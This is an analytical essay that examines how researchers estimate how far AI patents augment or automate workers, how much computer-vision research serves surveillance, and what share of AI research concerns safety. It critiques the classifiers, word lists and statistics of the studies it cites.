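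Ranking is still useful because the links are unevenly spread. The method can show, for example, that engineers are more exposed to augmentation than machinists are. It could also compare AI with other technologies. If AI patents received 20 percent of all augmentation links but only 10 percent of all automation links, AI would lean more toward augmentation than the average patent does. This would not mean that two thirds of AI patents assist workers, because the cut-off produces the even split between all augmentation and automation links.

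Autor and colleagues report augmentation shares for classes of technology, on a scale from 0 (all automation) to 1 (all augmentation). On average, classes in instruments and information technology are the most augmenting, and those in engineering, construction and mining are the most automating. Many AI patents fall under information technology, so they may lean toward augmentation relative to other patents. But that category includes much besides AI, the patents stop in 2018, and the shares depend on the same cut-off.

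One patent can also affect occupations differently. For example, a patent on storing confidential information is linked to augmentation for computer scientists and to automation for billing clerks. This is plausible because programmers could use the technology to build systems that do the clerks' work. The patent as a whole fits neither category, so an analyst calculating the share of augmenting patents must decide whose work counts. Counting every patent that augments at least one occupation will give a much higher share than excluding those that also automate another.

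### Naming patents by their effect on employment

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Displacement or Augmentation?*, sorted AI patents by what the technology can do and estimated how each kind affected employment. They named the kinds based on these estimates instead of deciding beforehand which ones assist workers.

Their seven functions are language, perception, engagement with users, inference, decision-making, learning and creativity. They based these on a theory of cognition by the computer scientist Allen Newell and on the list of mental functions in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. They used Qwen2.5-14b-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba, to classify 5.3 million US patent applications filed between 2007 and 2023. For each application, they gave the model the abstract and asked whether it was directly related to AI, yes or no. If it was, they asked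 seven more questions, one for each function, so a patent can have several functions.

To check the labels, Chen and Wang asked the model to explain its answers for a random subset and read some of the explanations. For example, the model identified perception in an insurance company's system for assessing damage from photographs, even though the abstract didn't use the word. Reading explanations can catch obvious mistakes, but unlike separate hand labelling, it doesn't produce an error rate. The "creativity" label seems especially doubtful. Creativity is the fastest-growing function, which Chen and Wang attribute to growth in data analysis and machine-learning algorithms, so the label may cover much that few people would call creative.

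Chen and Wang measured employment using online career profiles collected by the company Revelio Labs, which show who joins and leaves each occupation within a firm. They identified the occupations exposed to each AI function from the skills listed in O*NET. AI patents for engagement, learning and creativity raised employment in the exposed occupations, and patents for perception lowered it. They then classified perception patents as displacing, and patents involving engagement, learning, creativity, language or decision-making as augmenting.

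A growing firm might both hire more people and get more patents, so Chen and Wang also used examiner leniency as an instrumental variable. The US patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random within each technical unit, and some examiners approve more applications than others. Firms that happened to get lenient examiners received more patents for reasons unrelated to their plans or prospects.

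This isolates the effect of being granted a patent, which can differ from the effect of the technology. A firm can often use its own invention without a patent, but a patent stops competitors from using it, which may raise the firm's revenue and lead it to hire. Employment might therefore rise after a grant because the firm has a stronger market position. Comparing the functions reduces this problem, because a general boost from owning patents would not explain why perception patents have the opposite effect.

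The study also measures employment at the firm that owns the patent, but the affected workers may be elsewhere. If a company patents a vision system and sells it to warehouses, it may hire engineers and salespeople while its customers lay off parcel sorters. To account for this difference between inventor and customer, Hémous and colleagues linked automation patents to wages in the places where a firm sells its machines.

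The labels have some support from outcomes that Chen and Wang didn't use to create them. Augmenting patents raised the firms' productivity, while displacing patents lowered their operating and wage costs without raising productivity, which is roughly what one would expect if the labels were right. But these are averages over large groups of patents, and they can't show that an individual perception patent displaces anyone. Under this scheme, a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to examine would be displacing, and so would a program that reads the scan without a radiologist. If the first program also answers the radiologist's questions, it would be both displacing and augmenting.

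### Can such labels be used in advance?

A funder would want to know what a new technology will do before it affects anyone's job. Chen and Wang's categories can be applied to a patent application as soon as it is published, because the model needs only the abstract. But the labels "augmenting" and "displacing" are based on how each function affected employment between 2007 and 2023, so applying them to new patents amounts to predicting that those effects will continue.

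The effects that Autor and colleagues measured changed considerably between their two periods, even though they used the same procedure in both. AI functions may be even less stable. An engagement patent from 2012 might cover a menu that adapts to the user, while one from 2026 might cover a system that handles an entire customer complaint. Both respond to people, but only the second could do most of a customer service agent's job. A recent general-purpose model that interprets images, holds conversations and makes plans would probably be labeled with most of the seven functions, so we would learn little about it from the labels.

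Researchers could test the labels by assigning them to functions using employment data up to, say, 2015 and checking whether they predict employment changes between 2016 and 2023. If perception patents kept lowering employment and engagement patents kept raising it, a funder would have some reason to use the labels to forecast. Without such a test, the labels are better read as a description of what happened at American public companies over a particular period.

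### Inferring replacement from the kind of task

Some studies published in 2025 concluded that automation dominates AI patents. They matched patents to tasks and classified each patent by the kind of task it matched. They treated a patent as likely to replace the worker if the task is predictable and done alone, and as more likely to help the worker if the task calls for judgement or dealing with other people. This method needs no employment data, so it can be used on patents that are only a few months old.

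The reasoning has some basis in history. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, traditional computers followed explicit rules, which made them good at routine tasks and poor at anything needing improvisation. After 1980, employment of typists, bank tellers and machinists, who all did a lot of routine work, declined relative to other occupations.

But Autor and colleagues found that some of the same occupations had done well between 1940 and 1980. Stenographers, typists and secretaries, along with metal workers and mechanics, were well above the median for new job titles in that period, then fell sharply in the ranking. Typing was fairly predictable throughout, so predictability can't explain why typists prospered in one period and declined in the next. Something else must matter, such as the technology available and the demand for documents.

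The fact that people do a task alone is even weaker evidence that a patent aims to replace them. Electricians strip cable alone, and the work is predictable, but innovation gave them a better cable stripper. Patent examiners do much of their reading and searching alone, yet Acemoglu and colleagues give software that supports examiners' decisions as an example of pro-worker AI. A task done alone may be easier to hand over to a machine, since nobody else has to adjust, but that doesn't show that the inventor or the employer intends to automate it.

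Reliability also matters, and it depends on the technology as well as the task. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a machine has to be nearly flawless to work unsupervised, whereas a tool that advises a worker can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. The same task could therefore be suited to assistance now and to replacement once the technology improves. AI also learns from examples, so it can handle some tasks that nobody could reduce to rules. This makes predictability a poorer guide to what AI will replace than it was for earlier software.

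A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the strength of this evidence. Suppose 60 percent of AI patents match predictable, solitary tasks. The share that replace workers is then

0.6 × r + 0.4 × s

where r is the fraction of those patents that replace workers and s is the fraction of the remaining patents that do. If r is 70 percent and s is 30 percent, 54 percent of all the patents replace workers. If r is 40 percent and s is 10 percent, only 28 percent do. The matching supplies the 60 percent, but it provides no information about r or s, and the conclusion that automation dominates is true in the first case and false in the second.

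Matching patents only to existing tasks cannot identify inventions that create new tasks. A list of electricians' tasks written before fibre optics existed would not include installing fibre-optic cable, so a fibre-optic patent would match either nothing or an older task, such as pulling cable. An analyst who drops unmatched patents leaves out the task-creating technologies that Acemoglu and colleagues value most, while one who assigns every patent to its closest match will count some of those technologies as automation.

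### Published figures for AI

No published figure for the share of AI patents that augment workers is reliable enough to quote as fact, and the closest candidates disagree. Inference from task traits suggests that automation dominates. Under Chen and Wang's labels, the two most common functions, engagement and creativity, are both augmenting, so a simple count would probably find that augmentation dominates. The technology classes in Autor and colleagues' study also hint that augmentation dominates, but most of the patents in that study are not about AI. These results needn't contradict each other, because the first is based on the nature of tasks, the second on employment at the firms that own the patents, and the third on similarity to job titles.

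Patents that resemble an occupation's outputs and patents that resemble its tasks had opposite effects on American employment over many decades, so patent text contains some information about whether a technology assists workers or replaces them. That justifies using the text to compare occupations, or to compare AI with other technologies, but not to estimate what percentage of AI assists workers or replaces them.

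Reading a small sample by hand might work better than any of these methods. By reading 400 randomly chosen AI patents, people could estimate the share that describe a system performing a task without a worker to within about five percentage points. For each patent, they would have to record which worker it concerns, allow for it replacing one occupation and assisting another, and be able to answer that the text doesn't say. That answer might be the most common, which would be worth knowing before anyone trains a classifier that has to choose between "replaces" and "assists".

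## How much computer-vision research serves surveillance?

Estimates of how much computer-vision research serves surveillance range from 5.5 percent to 90 percent. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a 2022 CSET brief by Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, looked for six research tasks in about 260,000 papers and found them in 5.5 percent. Kalluri and colleagues (preprint 2023, published in *Nature* in 2025) read 100 papers closely and found that 90 of them extracted data about people. Both figures could be right, because the two teams studied different papers and counted different things.

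### Six research tasks

Acharya and colleagues started with CSET's collection of over 100 million publications, which merges six academic databases. They used one classifier to pick out the computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019 and another to extract the research tasks, such as "object detection", that each title and abstract mentioned. The second classifier was trained on data from Papers With Code, a website that lists more than a thousand vision tasks. Both classifiers worked only on English text, so the count leaves out research published in Chinese.

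The 2019 papers alone yielded over a million task terms, nearly all of them rare. The researchers reviewed the hundred most common terms, along with the fastest-growing ones, and chose six tasks that involve watching people:

- face recognition
- person re-identification, which means finding the same person again at another time or place
- action recognition, such as detecting that someone is running
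- emotion recognition
- crowd counting
- facial spoofing detection, which catches people trying to fool a face recognition system

For each task, the researchers checked that the website or a review paper mentioned surveillance as a use. They then searched for synonyms until they found no new ones, which gave them about 40 terms. About 14,000 papers matched. The share of papers that matched hardly changed over the five years and was between 4 and 8 percent in most regions.

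They excluded tasks about vehicles, such as recognising the same car in several images. They also excluded the phrases "video surveillance" and "public safety", because these don't name a particular research problem, but the total would have stayed under 7 percent with them included. Excluding general-purpose tasks matters far more. These tasks, which include object detection, appeared in roughly half of the 2019 papers. A paper like the original YOLO one would therefore probably not count, even if many security cameras used the program.

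One of the brief's own examples shows that this choice leaves out research that improved surveillance. Papers on person re-identification roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2019, to almost 600 a year. The most cited of the 2019 papers described a system that tracked people across six cameras in a supermarket, and it attributed most of the recent progress to general methods for training neural networks, which Acharya and colleagues did not count. Those methods also improve medical imaging and much else, so counting all of them as surveillance research would be misleading too.

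The six tasks also have harmless uses, such as tagging friends in photos. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the link between spoofing detection and surveillance may be limited. They call their analysis conservative but give no precision or recall for the labelled papers. With 80 percent recall and a 2 percent false-positive rate, as in the earlier example, a measured share of 5.5 percent would mean a true share of 4.5 percent.

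### Reading papers and the patents that cite them

Kalluri and colleagues collected papers published from 1990 to 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's leading conference. They used Marx and Fuegi's citation data to link these papers to the patents that cite them, which gave them more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. For the close reading, they randomly drew 100 pairs, ten a year from 2010 onward, each consisting of a paper and a patent that cites it.

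Six researchers, some of them computer-vision experts and some outsiders, read the documents line by line, including the figures. They developed most of the categories as they read. They set up the category for non-human data in advance, so that they would not overlook documents that had nothing to do with people. Each document went into the most specific category that applied:

| Data extracted | Papers | Patents |
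|---|---|---|
| Human body parts, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
| Human bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal data, such as a sketch of someone's clothing | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified, such as "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90 percent of papers and 86 percent of patents. The preprint's main text gives 90 percent for papers and patents together, but its counts come to 176 out of 200, or 88 percent. Because the sample has only 100 papers, sampling error gives the figure for papers a range of about 83 to 94 percent. Half of the documents were each coded by more than one person, but the coders settled disagreements by discussion, so there is no kappa to measure their agreement.

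The definition of surveillance affects these figures more than sampling error does. Kalluri and colleagues adopted a general definition that covers extracting data connected to people, so the 90 percent includes programs that pick out the objects in a picture of an office as well as programs that recognise faces. Many readers would call a program surveillance only if somebody uses it to watch other people. Counting only research that targets bodies and body parts lowers the shares to 71 percent of papers and 65 percent of patents, and even these include work such as detecting pedestrians so that a car can avoid them.

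The team also recorded who receives the data and what they do with it. The uses ranged from modelling people for no stated purpose, through "soft influence" such as targeted advertising, to "hard control" such as patrolling a border. None of the 200 documents guaranteed that the data would stay with the person it describes. Percentages for these uses would come closest to measuring what most people mean by surveillance research. The preprint doesn't give any, partly because papers and patents describe uses less consistently than they describe data.

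### Searching patents for surveillance words

Kalluri and colleagues could not read the whole corpus, so they searched the patents for words that their close reading had linked to surveillance. The preprint's list has 57 entries. Some, such as "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "prisoner", are strong signs. Others are weaker, including "face", "hand", "man", "office", "purchase", "recommend", "security" and "street". The researchers counted a patent as a surveillance patent if any listed word appeared anywhere in its abstract or body.

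The researchers checked the list by sampling ten patents containing each word and dropping words that proved unreliable, such as "store", which can mean a shop but usually refers to computer memory. A sample of ten is enough to catch a word that is nearly always misleading, but it can miss one that is only occasionally misleading. If a word is misleading in a tenth of the patents that contain it, there is a 35 percent chance that it is misleading in none of the ten sampled.

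Small errors also add up over a long list. If each of the 57 words produced a false match in 1 percent of unrelated patents, independently of the others, the search would flag 44 percent of those patents. Phrases such as "on the other hand" and "Patent Office" could easily cause false matches if the program ignored context.

Still, the search flagged just over 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, about half, while human readers found human data in 86 percent of their sample. The search therefore seems to miss many patents that meet the broad definition, and it could also be flagging many that have nothing to do with watching people. Comparing the readers' label for each of the 100 hand-coded patents with the search result would be a good test of this.

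The next step was to label the papers. A paper counts as used in surveillance if at least one of the patents citing it contains at least one of the words. This rule favours papers that many patents cite. Suppose the search flags 30 percent of patents completely at random. The chance that a paper gets the label is then

1 − 0.7ⁿ

where n is the number of patents citing it:

| Patents citing the paper | Chance of the surveillance label |
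|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

A paper with five citing patents would get the label 83 percent of the time even though the label means nothing. So the finding that 79 percent of patent-cited papers from the 2010s are cited by at least one surveillance patent doesn't mean that 79 percent of the patents citing them concern surveillance. It would be more informative to count each paper by the share of its citing patents that are flagged, so that a paper with one flagged patent out of five counts as one fifth.

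The rule also weakens one of the study's main arguments. Kalluri and colleagues concluded that surveillance research is normal across the field, not the work of a few rogue institutions. They looked at every institution, country and subfield with at least ten patent-cited papers. In 74 percent of institutions, 83 percent of countries and 69 percent of subfields, most of those papers were cited by at least one surveillance patent. But if about half of all patents are flagged and many papers have several citing patents, most institutions would show such a majority even if patents were flagged at random. Subfields with no obvious connection to people, such as computer graphics, also contribute many labelled papers. This could mean that surveillance draws on the whole field, as the study concludes, or that the label doesn't separate surveillance from other uses very well.

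According to Trinity College Dublin, where study co-leader Abeba Birhane works, the top producers were Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, and the top countries were the United States, China and Britain. These rankings are based on counts, so an institution can rank high simply by publishing a lot of computer-vision research.

### What grew fivefold?

The study's best-known result is that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The final version calls these patents "surveillance-enabling", according to The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025). This term is more cautious than the preprint's "surveillance patents" and better suits a word search, because finding a word in a patent doesn't show that anyone used the invention to watch people.

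The preprint's figures allow the increase to be split into two parts:

| | 1990s | 2010s | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers cited by a patent | 664 | 2,327 | 3.5 times |
| Share with a surveillance patent | 50% | 79% | 1.6 times |
| Papers with a surveillance patent | about 332 | about 1,838 | 5.5 times |

The data for each decade cover eight years. CVPR did not take place in 1990 or 1995, and the researchers left out 2018 and 2019 because patents had not yet had time to cite papers from those years.

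Most of the increase came from growth in the number of papers that any patent cites. If the surveillance share had stayed at 50 percent, the number of papers with surveillance patents would still have risen 3.5 times. The conference also grew. Garcia and Katirai describe computer-vision conferences as growing from small university seminars in the 1980s to events with more than 12,000 attendees in 2024. The number of papers with surveillance patents could therefore rise fivefold even if the direction of research changed much less.

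The rise from 50 to 79 percent has several possible explanations. Inventors may have turned more towards analysing people. Patents may have become longer, which gives a listed word more chances to appear. Or later papers may have more patents citing them. In the random example above, going from two citing patents per paper to four would raise the labelled share from 51 to 76 percent with no change in what the patents are about. Papers from the 1990s, though, have had two more decades to collect citations, which should have raised their share. Comparing only papers with the same number of citing patents would help distinguish between these explanations.

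Paper titles provide some separate evidence that the field turned towards people and their activities. Kalluri and colleagues compared how often words appeared in CVPR titles in the 1990s and the 2010s, leaving out common words and the names of machine-learning models. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the earlier decade, while "semantic", "action" and "person" were typical of the later one. This comparison doesn't depend on patents or on the list of surveillance words. However, an interest in recognising actions isn't necessarily an interest in surveillance.

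### People as "objects"

Kalluri and colleagues argue that their counts may be too low because many documents avoid mentioning people. One paper in their sample defines "objects" to include both the things people handle and parts of the human body. Another calls people, animals and vehicles "moving objects" in a passage about a surveillance system. A third never mentions people in its text, but its first figure lists "person" and "person sitting" among its categories in tiny print. A fourth doesn't mention people in its text or figures, and Kalluri's team discovered only from its datasets that it had been demonstrated on images of people walking on a sidewalk.

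A word search would miss documents like these, so there is good reason to read some papers in full. This is also a weakness in the method of Acharya and colleagues, who looked only at titles and abstracts. For a small number of patents, Kalluri and colleagues could search only the abstract, which would lower their count further.

But these omissions make the published figures a lower bound only if the search missed more documents than it wrongly flagged, and the study doesn't estimate either number. The at-least-one rule also raises the share of papers.

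The reason researchers write this way is harder to establish. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, called the habit dehumanising and argued that it makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. A computer-vision researcher could reply that "object" is a technical term for whatever a program is trained to find, and that the same method works on people and chairs. In either case, an outside reader can't tell from the word that the targets are human, so the writer's motive doesn't matter much for counting.

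Birhane goes further in the Trinity statement and says the field has increasingly adapted its language to hide surveillance. The examples in the preprint come from papers from 2010 onward, so they show that the practice exists but not that it has become more common. To show an increase, researchers would have to read papers from the 1990s in the same way.

Published responses have dealt more with the study's message than with its counting method. In an accompanying commentary in *Nature*, Jathan Sadowski agreed that the study reveals an "intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance, according to Nature Asia's Japanese and English press notice, *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025). In *Abstracted Away* (2026), a group of AI researchers recall that the study helped lead them to question their own research agendas. Neither response tests the word list or the at-least-one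 rule.

### Why the figures differ

The published shares answer several different questions:

| Papers studied | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English-language vision papers, 2015–2019 | Six surveillance tasks | 5.5% |
| The same papers | Also terms such as "video surveillance" | Under 7% |
| 100 patent-cited CVPR papers, from 2010 onward | Data on bodies or body parts | 71% |
| The same 100 papers | Any human data | 90% |
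| Patent-cited CVPR papers, 2010s | At least one patent with a listed word | 79% |

Much of the gap comes from how the two studies count general-purpose research. If Acharya and colleagues had counted every paper on a common general-purpose task, their share would have risen from about 6 percent to at least half. That count would measure what research makes possible and would include much work that has never had anything to do with surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues don't count a general-purpose method automatically, but they count it as extracting human data if the paper demonstrates it on pictures of people or streets. Many papers do this because such pictures are common in the field's standard datasets.

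The two studies also sampled different papers. Acharya and colleagues included all kinds of journals and conferences, where vision papers may be about crops or machine parts. Kalluri and colleagues used one leading conference and hand-coded only papers that patents had already cited. A method for recognising faces probably has more commercial uses than a theorem about camera geometry, so patent-cited papers may well contain more human data than the rest. Papers cited by many patents may also be over-represented. If Kalluri and colleagues drew their paper-patent pairs from a list of all citations, a paper cited by fifty patents was fifty times as likely to be chosen as a paper cited by one.

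The 79 percent also applies only to papers cited by patents, not to the whole field. If patents cite 40 percent of a conference's papers, and surveillance patents cite 79 percent of those, then surveillance patents cite about 32 percent of all the papers.

About one vision paper in eighteen names a research problem closely tied to watching people, and roughly seven in ten of the patent-cited papers that Kalluri and colleagues read extract data about human bodies. Neither figure measures how much computer-vision research has been used for surveillance. Searching the CVPR papers for the six tasks would show how much of the gap between the two figures comes from the definition and how much from the choice of papers. The search would take little work because both studies published their word lists.

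The definition also affects comparisons between countries. Acharya and colleagues found that researchers in China produced 42 percent of the world's visual surveillance papers in 2019, up from 36 percent in 2015. But surveillance tasks made up 6 percent of Chinese vision research, close to the world average, compared with 4 percent in the United States and the European Union. China also devotes more of its AI research to computer vision, 39 percent compared with 30 percent worldwide. Multiplying these shares puts surveillance tasks at about 2.3 percent of Chinese AI research and 1.7 percent worldwide. China's lead is therefore much smaller in the share of its research devoted to surveillance than in the number of papers.

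### Sponsors, contracts and exports

Garcia and Katirai measured computer vision's ties to surveillance by studying conference sponsors instead of the text of papers and patents. They collected the sponsors of CVPR and two other leading conferences from 2004 to 2024 and removed publishers, universities and others that don't use computer vision, which left 469 companies and research institutes. To find military and surveillance ties, they checked each sponsor's website, then searched the web, and then consulted six databases of military and surveillance companies. They found military ties for 29 percent of sponsors and surveillance ties for another 15 percent.

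The 15 percent figure is probably too low, because a sponsor with both military and surveillance ties counts only as military. It is also a share of sponsors, not of research. A large company with one police contract counts as much as a company that makes only face recognition systems, and neither label shows what kind of research the company wants. The trend is still informative, with surveillance companies almost absent in the early years and more common from about 2014, when deep learning was making face recognition much more accurate.

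Among American sponsors, 38 percent had military ties and 13 percent had surveillance ties. Among Chinese sponsors, 9 percent had military ties and 31 percent had surveillance ties. The Chinese percentages are based on only 64 sponsors. Sponsors with both kinds of ties were counted only as military, which lowers the American surveillance figure more than the Chinese one.

Government purchases are closer to actual use than papers or patents are. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that produce facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. One of these, from 2018, was for a system in Heilongjiang Province that had to cover at least 30 million people. Only 14 percent of the companies won any of the public security contracts,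 and these companies averaged about 26 each.

The researchers also used the companies' official software registrations to classify new products by intended customer. Even in facial recognition, the part of computer vision most closely linked to surveillance, on average only about 30 percent of new products were specifically for government, while 41 percent were for commercial customers and the rest were general. Commercial software can also be used to watch people, for example in shops, so these shares don't measure how much surveillance takes place. The registrations seem fairly complete, since they included all 103 releases that one large company, MegVii, had listed in its prospectus.

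Government and commercial customers are also hard to separate. Beraja and colleagues looked at companies that won a public security contract in a place with above-median political unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies were producing about 49 percent more software, including more commercial software. Their output had not followed a different trend before the contract, which supports the view that the contracts caused the increase. Counting only the government products would miss much of the effect of surveillance demand on innovation, but counting everything the companies made would include products that may have no surveillance use.

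Exports are another possible measure. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, started from a published bibliography on AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news reports for more deals, and had research assistants verify each one. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China exported 250 and the United States 215. To see how many deals the search had missed, they checked all 206 Google sources that the program had rejected and found that only two described deals.

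The ranking depends on the definition here too. When the researchers counted only "smart city" deals, China still came first with 158, but Germany replaced the United States in second place with 124. Their wider definition includes a German company's security system for a bridge and an Israeli company's tools for the Brazilian federal police. The count also gives a small deal the same weight as a nationwide camera network, and it relies on companies announcing their sales. American companies may be more reluctant to announce sales to autocracies, so Beraja and colleagues repeated their comparisons of China with the rest of the world, leaving out the United States, and got very similar results.

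## How much AI research is about safety?

For several years the usual answer was 2 percent. It came from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes statistics on research in new technologies. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles over the same period. These rounded totals give 2.5 percent, although ETO published the share as 2 percent. The news site Semafor publicised the figure in April 2024, adding that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1 percent of Chinese ones. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* then found about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023, still about 2 percent of the total.

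### The current share

ETO's online dashboard, the Research Almanac, now covers 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organisation, or 21 percent of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. It also lists 459,932 AI articles with an author at a Chinese organisation, or 25 percent of all AI articles, which implies a total of about 1.84 million. Safety's share is therefore about 3 percent, though it could be anywhere from 2.9 to 3.2 percent because ETO rounds its percentages.

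| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

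The rise from 2 to 3 percent is poor evidence of a trend, because ETO changed its data between releases. In the previous release, about 13,500 safety articles had American authors, or 30 percent of some 45,000. The new release has fewer than 12,000 such articles, even though it covers 2024 instead of 2018, and American safety research was much more common in 2024. ETO had improved how it identifies authors' organisations, which probably explains the drop.

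The growth rates are more reliable because each one compares two years within the same release. Safety articles grew faster than AI articles in all nine countries that appear in both of ETO's top-ten lists, so safety's share seems to have risen since 2019. The Chinese figures need extra care because, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, the Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and nobody knows whether Chinese-language research has the same share of safety work.

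### What ETO counts as safety

ETO defines AI safety research as research focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. This ordinarily includes:

- robustness, which means keeping a system working when its inputs are unusual or hostile
- explainability
- unwanted bias in AI systems or their training data
- alignment with human values and intentions
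- monitoring, control and testing of systems in use
- AI systems that can cooperate with people

The definition excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, philosophical arguments about what fairness should mean, studies that count safety papers, and AI applied to safety problems in other fields, such as crime prevention. It also excludes most policy research, because that work usually tries to change developers' incentives and doesn't show how to build a safer system. General improvements in accuracy don't qualify, even though they may make systems more reliable.

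An article counts as safety research only if safety is its main subject, so a closing paragraph on social impact in an unrelated paper isn't enough. Of the four readings of "aim", this criterion is closest to stated purpose, judged from the title and abstract.

ETO calls the definition "broad by design". Semafor pointed out that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity that also funds AI safety research. But a broad definition raises the figure for safety research, and a funder hoping to show that safety is neglected would want a low one.

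### How the classifier works

ETO's *Documentation* for its article database describes how ETO turned the definition into a program. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked whether each was about safety. Other CSET researchers separately labelled 256 of these articles, and their labels matched the staff's 75 percent of the time.

The team then used weak supervision, labeling articles with 83 rough rules that each had at least 74 percent precision. Sixty-nine rules looked for words or patterns in the title, abstract or place of publication, or checked the year. The other 14 depended on which group of similar texts an article belonged to. On average, each article received labels from about five rules. ETO trained a simple logistic regression classifier on the resulting labels. An article counts as AI safety only if a separate classifier also labels it as AI.

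Using an article's publication year as evidence that it is about safety can distort a measure of growth. If a rule favours recent articles, a 2023 article could get the safety label when an identical one from 2017 would not, and safety research would appear to grow faster than it did. It is unclear how much this affected the final classifier.

On articles labelled by hand, the classifier had 73.1 percent precision and 79.8 percent recall for safety articles, for an F1 of 76.3. ETO also reports that this F1 and the F1 for all other articles average 82.5, so the second must have been 88.7. Together, these scores imply that about 31 percent of the test articles were about safety and that the classifier wrongly labelled about 13 percent of the rest as safety articles.

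The classifier can't wrongly accept ordinary AI articles as often as it did articles in the test set, because it accepts only 3 percent of all AI articles. The test set must have contained an unusual number of borderline articles, which is sensible for training but leaves the false-positive rate on the full database unknown. With the earlier correction for rare categories, a measured share of 3 percent means a true share of 2.5 percent if the false-positive rate is 1 percent, and 1.3 percent if it is 2 percent.

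The staff agreed on 75 percent of the 256 double-labelled articles. If about 31 percent of those articles were about safety, that corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.4. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from people's different ideas of safety, and a better program wouldn't remove it.

### Safety research as clusters of citations

In an earlier CSET study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups papers into clusters by their citation links. They looked for research on robustness, interpretability (understanding the inner workings of a model), and reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback.

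The researchers started with 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers used one of their search terms and at least half were about AI. After reading titles, they cut the list to 13. They then read random samples of titles and abstracts and dropped every cluster in which fewer than 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight contained 15,197 papers, about 0.8 percent of the more than 1.9 million papers in all the clusters that were mostly about AI.

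This method includes some irrelevant papers and misses some safety papers. Weighting each cluster by its estimated fraction of relevant papers lowers the total to roughly 12,500. The method still misses safety papers in clusters devoted to other subjects, such as a reward-learning paper that mostly cites ordinary reinforcement learning. The count also depends on the search terms. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift", a standard robustness problem, because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning.

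The largest cluster had 4,406 papers, 29 percent of the total in these safety clusters, and dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples. These are inputs altered to make a model fail, such as a stop sign with stickers that cause a program to mistake it for a speed limit sign. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of this research problem had drawn attention away from related ones.

A similar search for "trustworthy AI" found 18 clusters containing 29,858 articles published over five years. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* notes that this is close to the Almanac's safety total at the time. But the two sets can't be the same articles, because privacy was one of the main topics in the trustworthy AI clusters and ETO's safety definition excludes most privacy research.

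### Every paper at three conferences

A more recent count uses a narrower definition and a much smaller corpus. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

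- AI safety, meaning misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced ("frontier") systems
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the safety class.

| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
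| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Most of the fivefold increase for surveillance came from growth in the number of papers that patents cite. For safety, the conferences grew about fourfold while safety's share of their papers grew 25-fold, so the shift toward safety is much larger than the growth in volume. The missing NeurIPS papers probably don't distort the 2026 figure much, since safety's share is similar at all three conferences.

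Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found almost the same trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including several on language processing and AI ethics. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. This supports the trend, but the two counts aren't fully independent. Both include the same three conferences and use a language model to sort abstracts into much the same four classes, so they may share mistakes.

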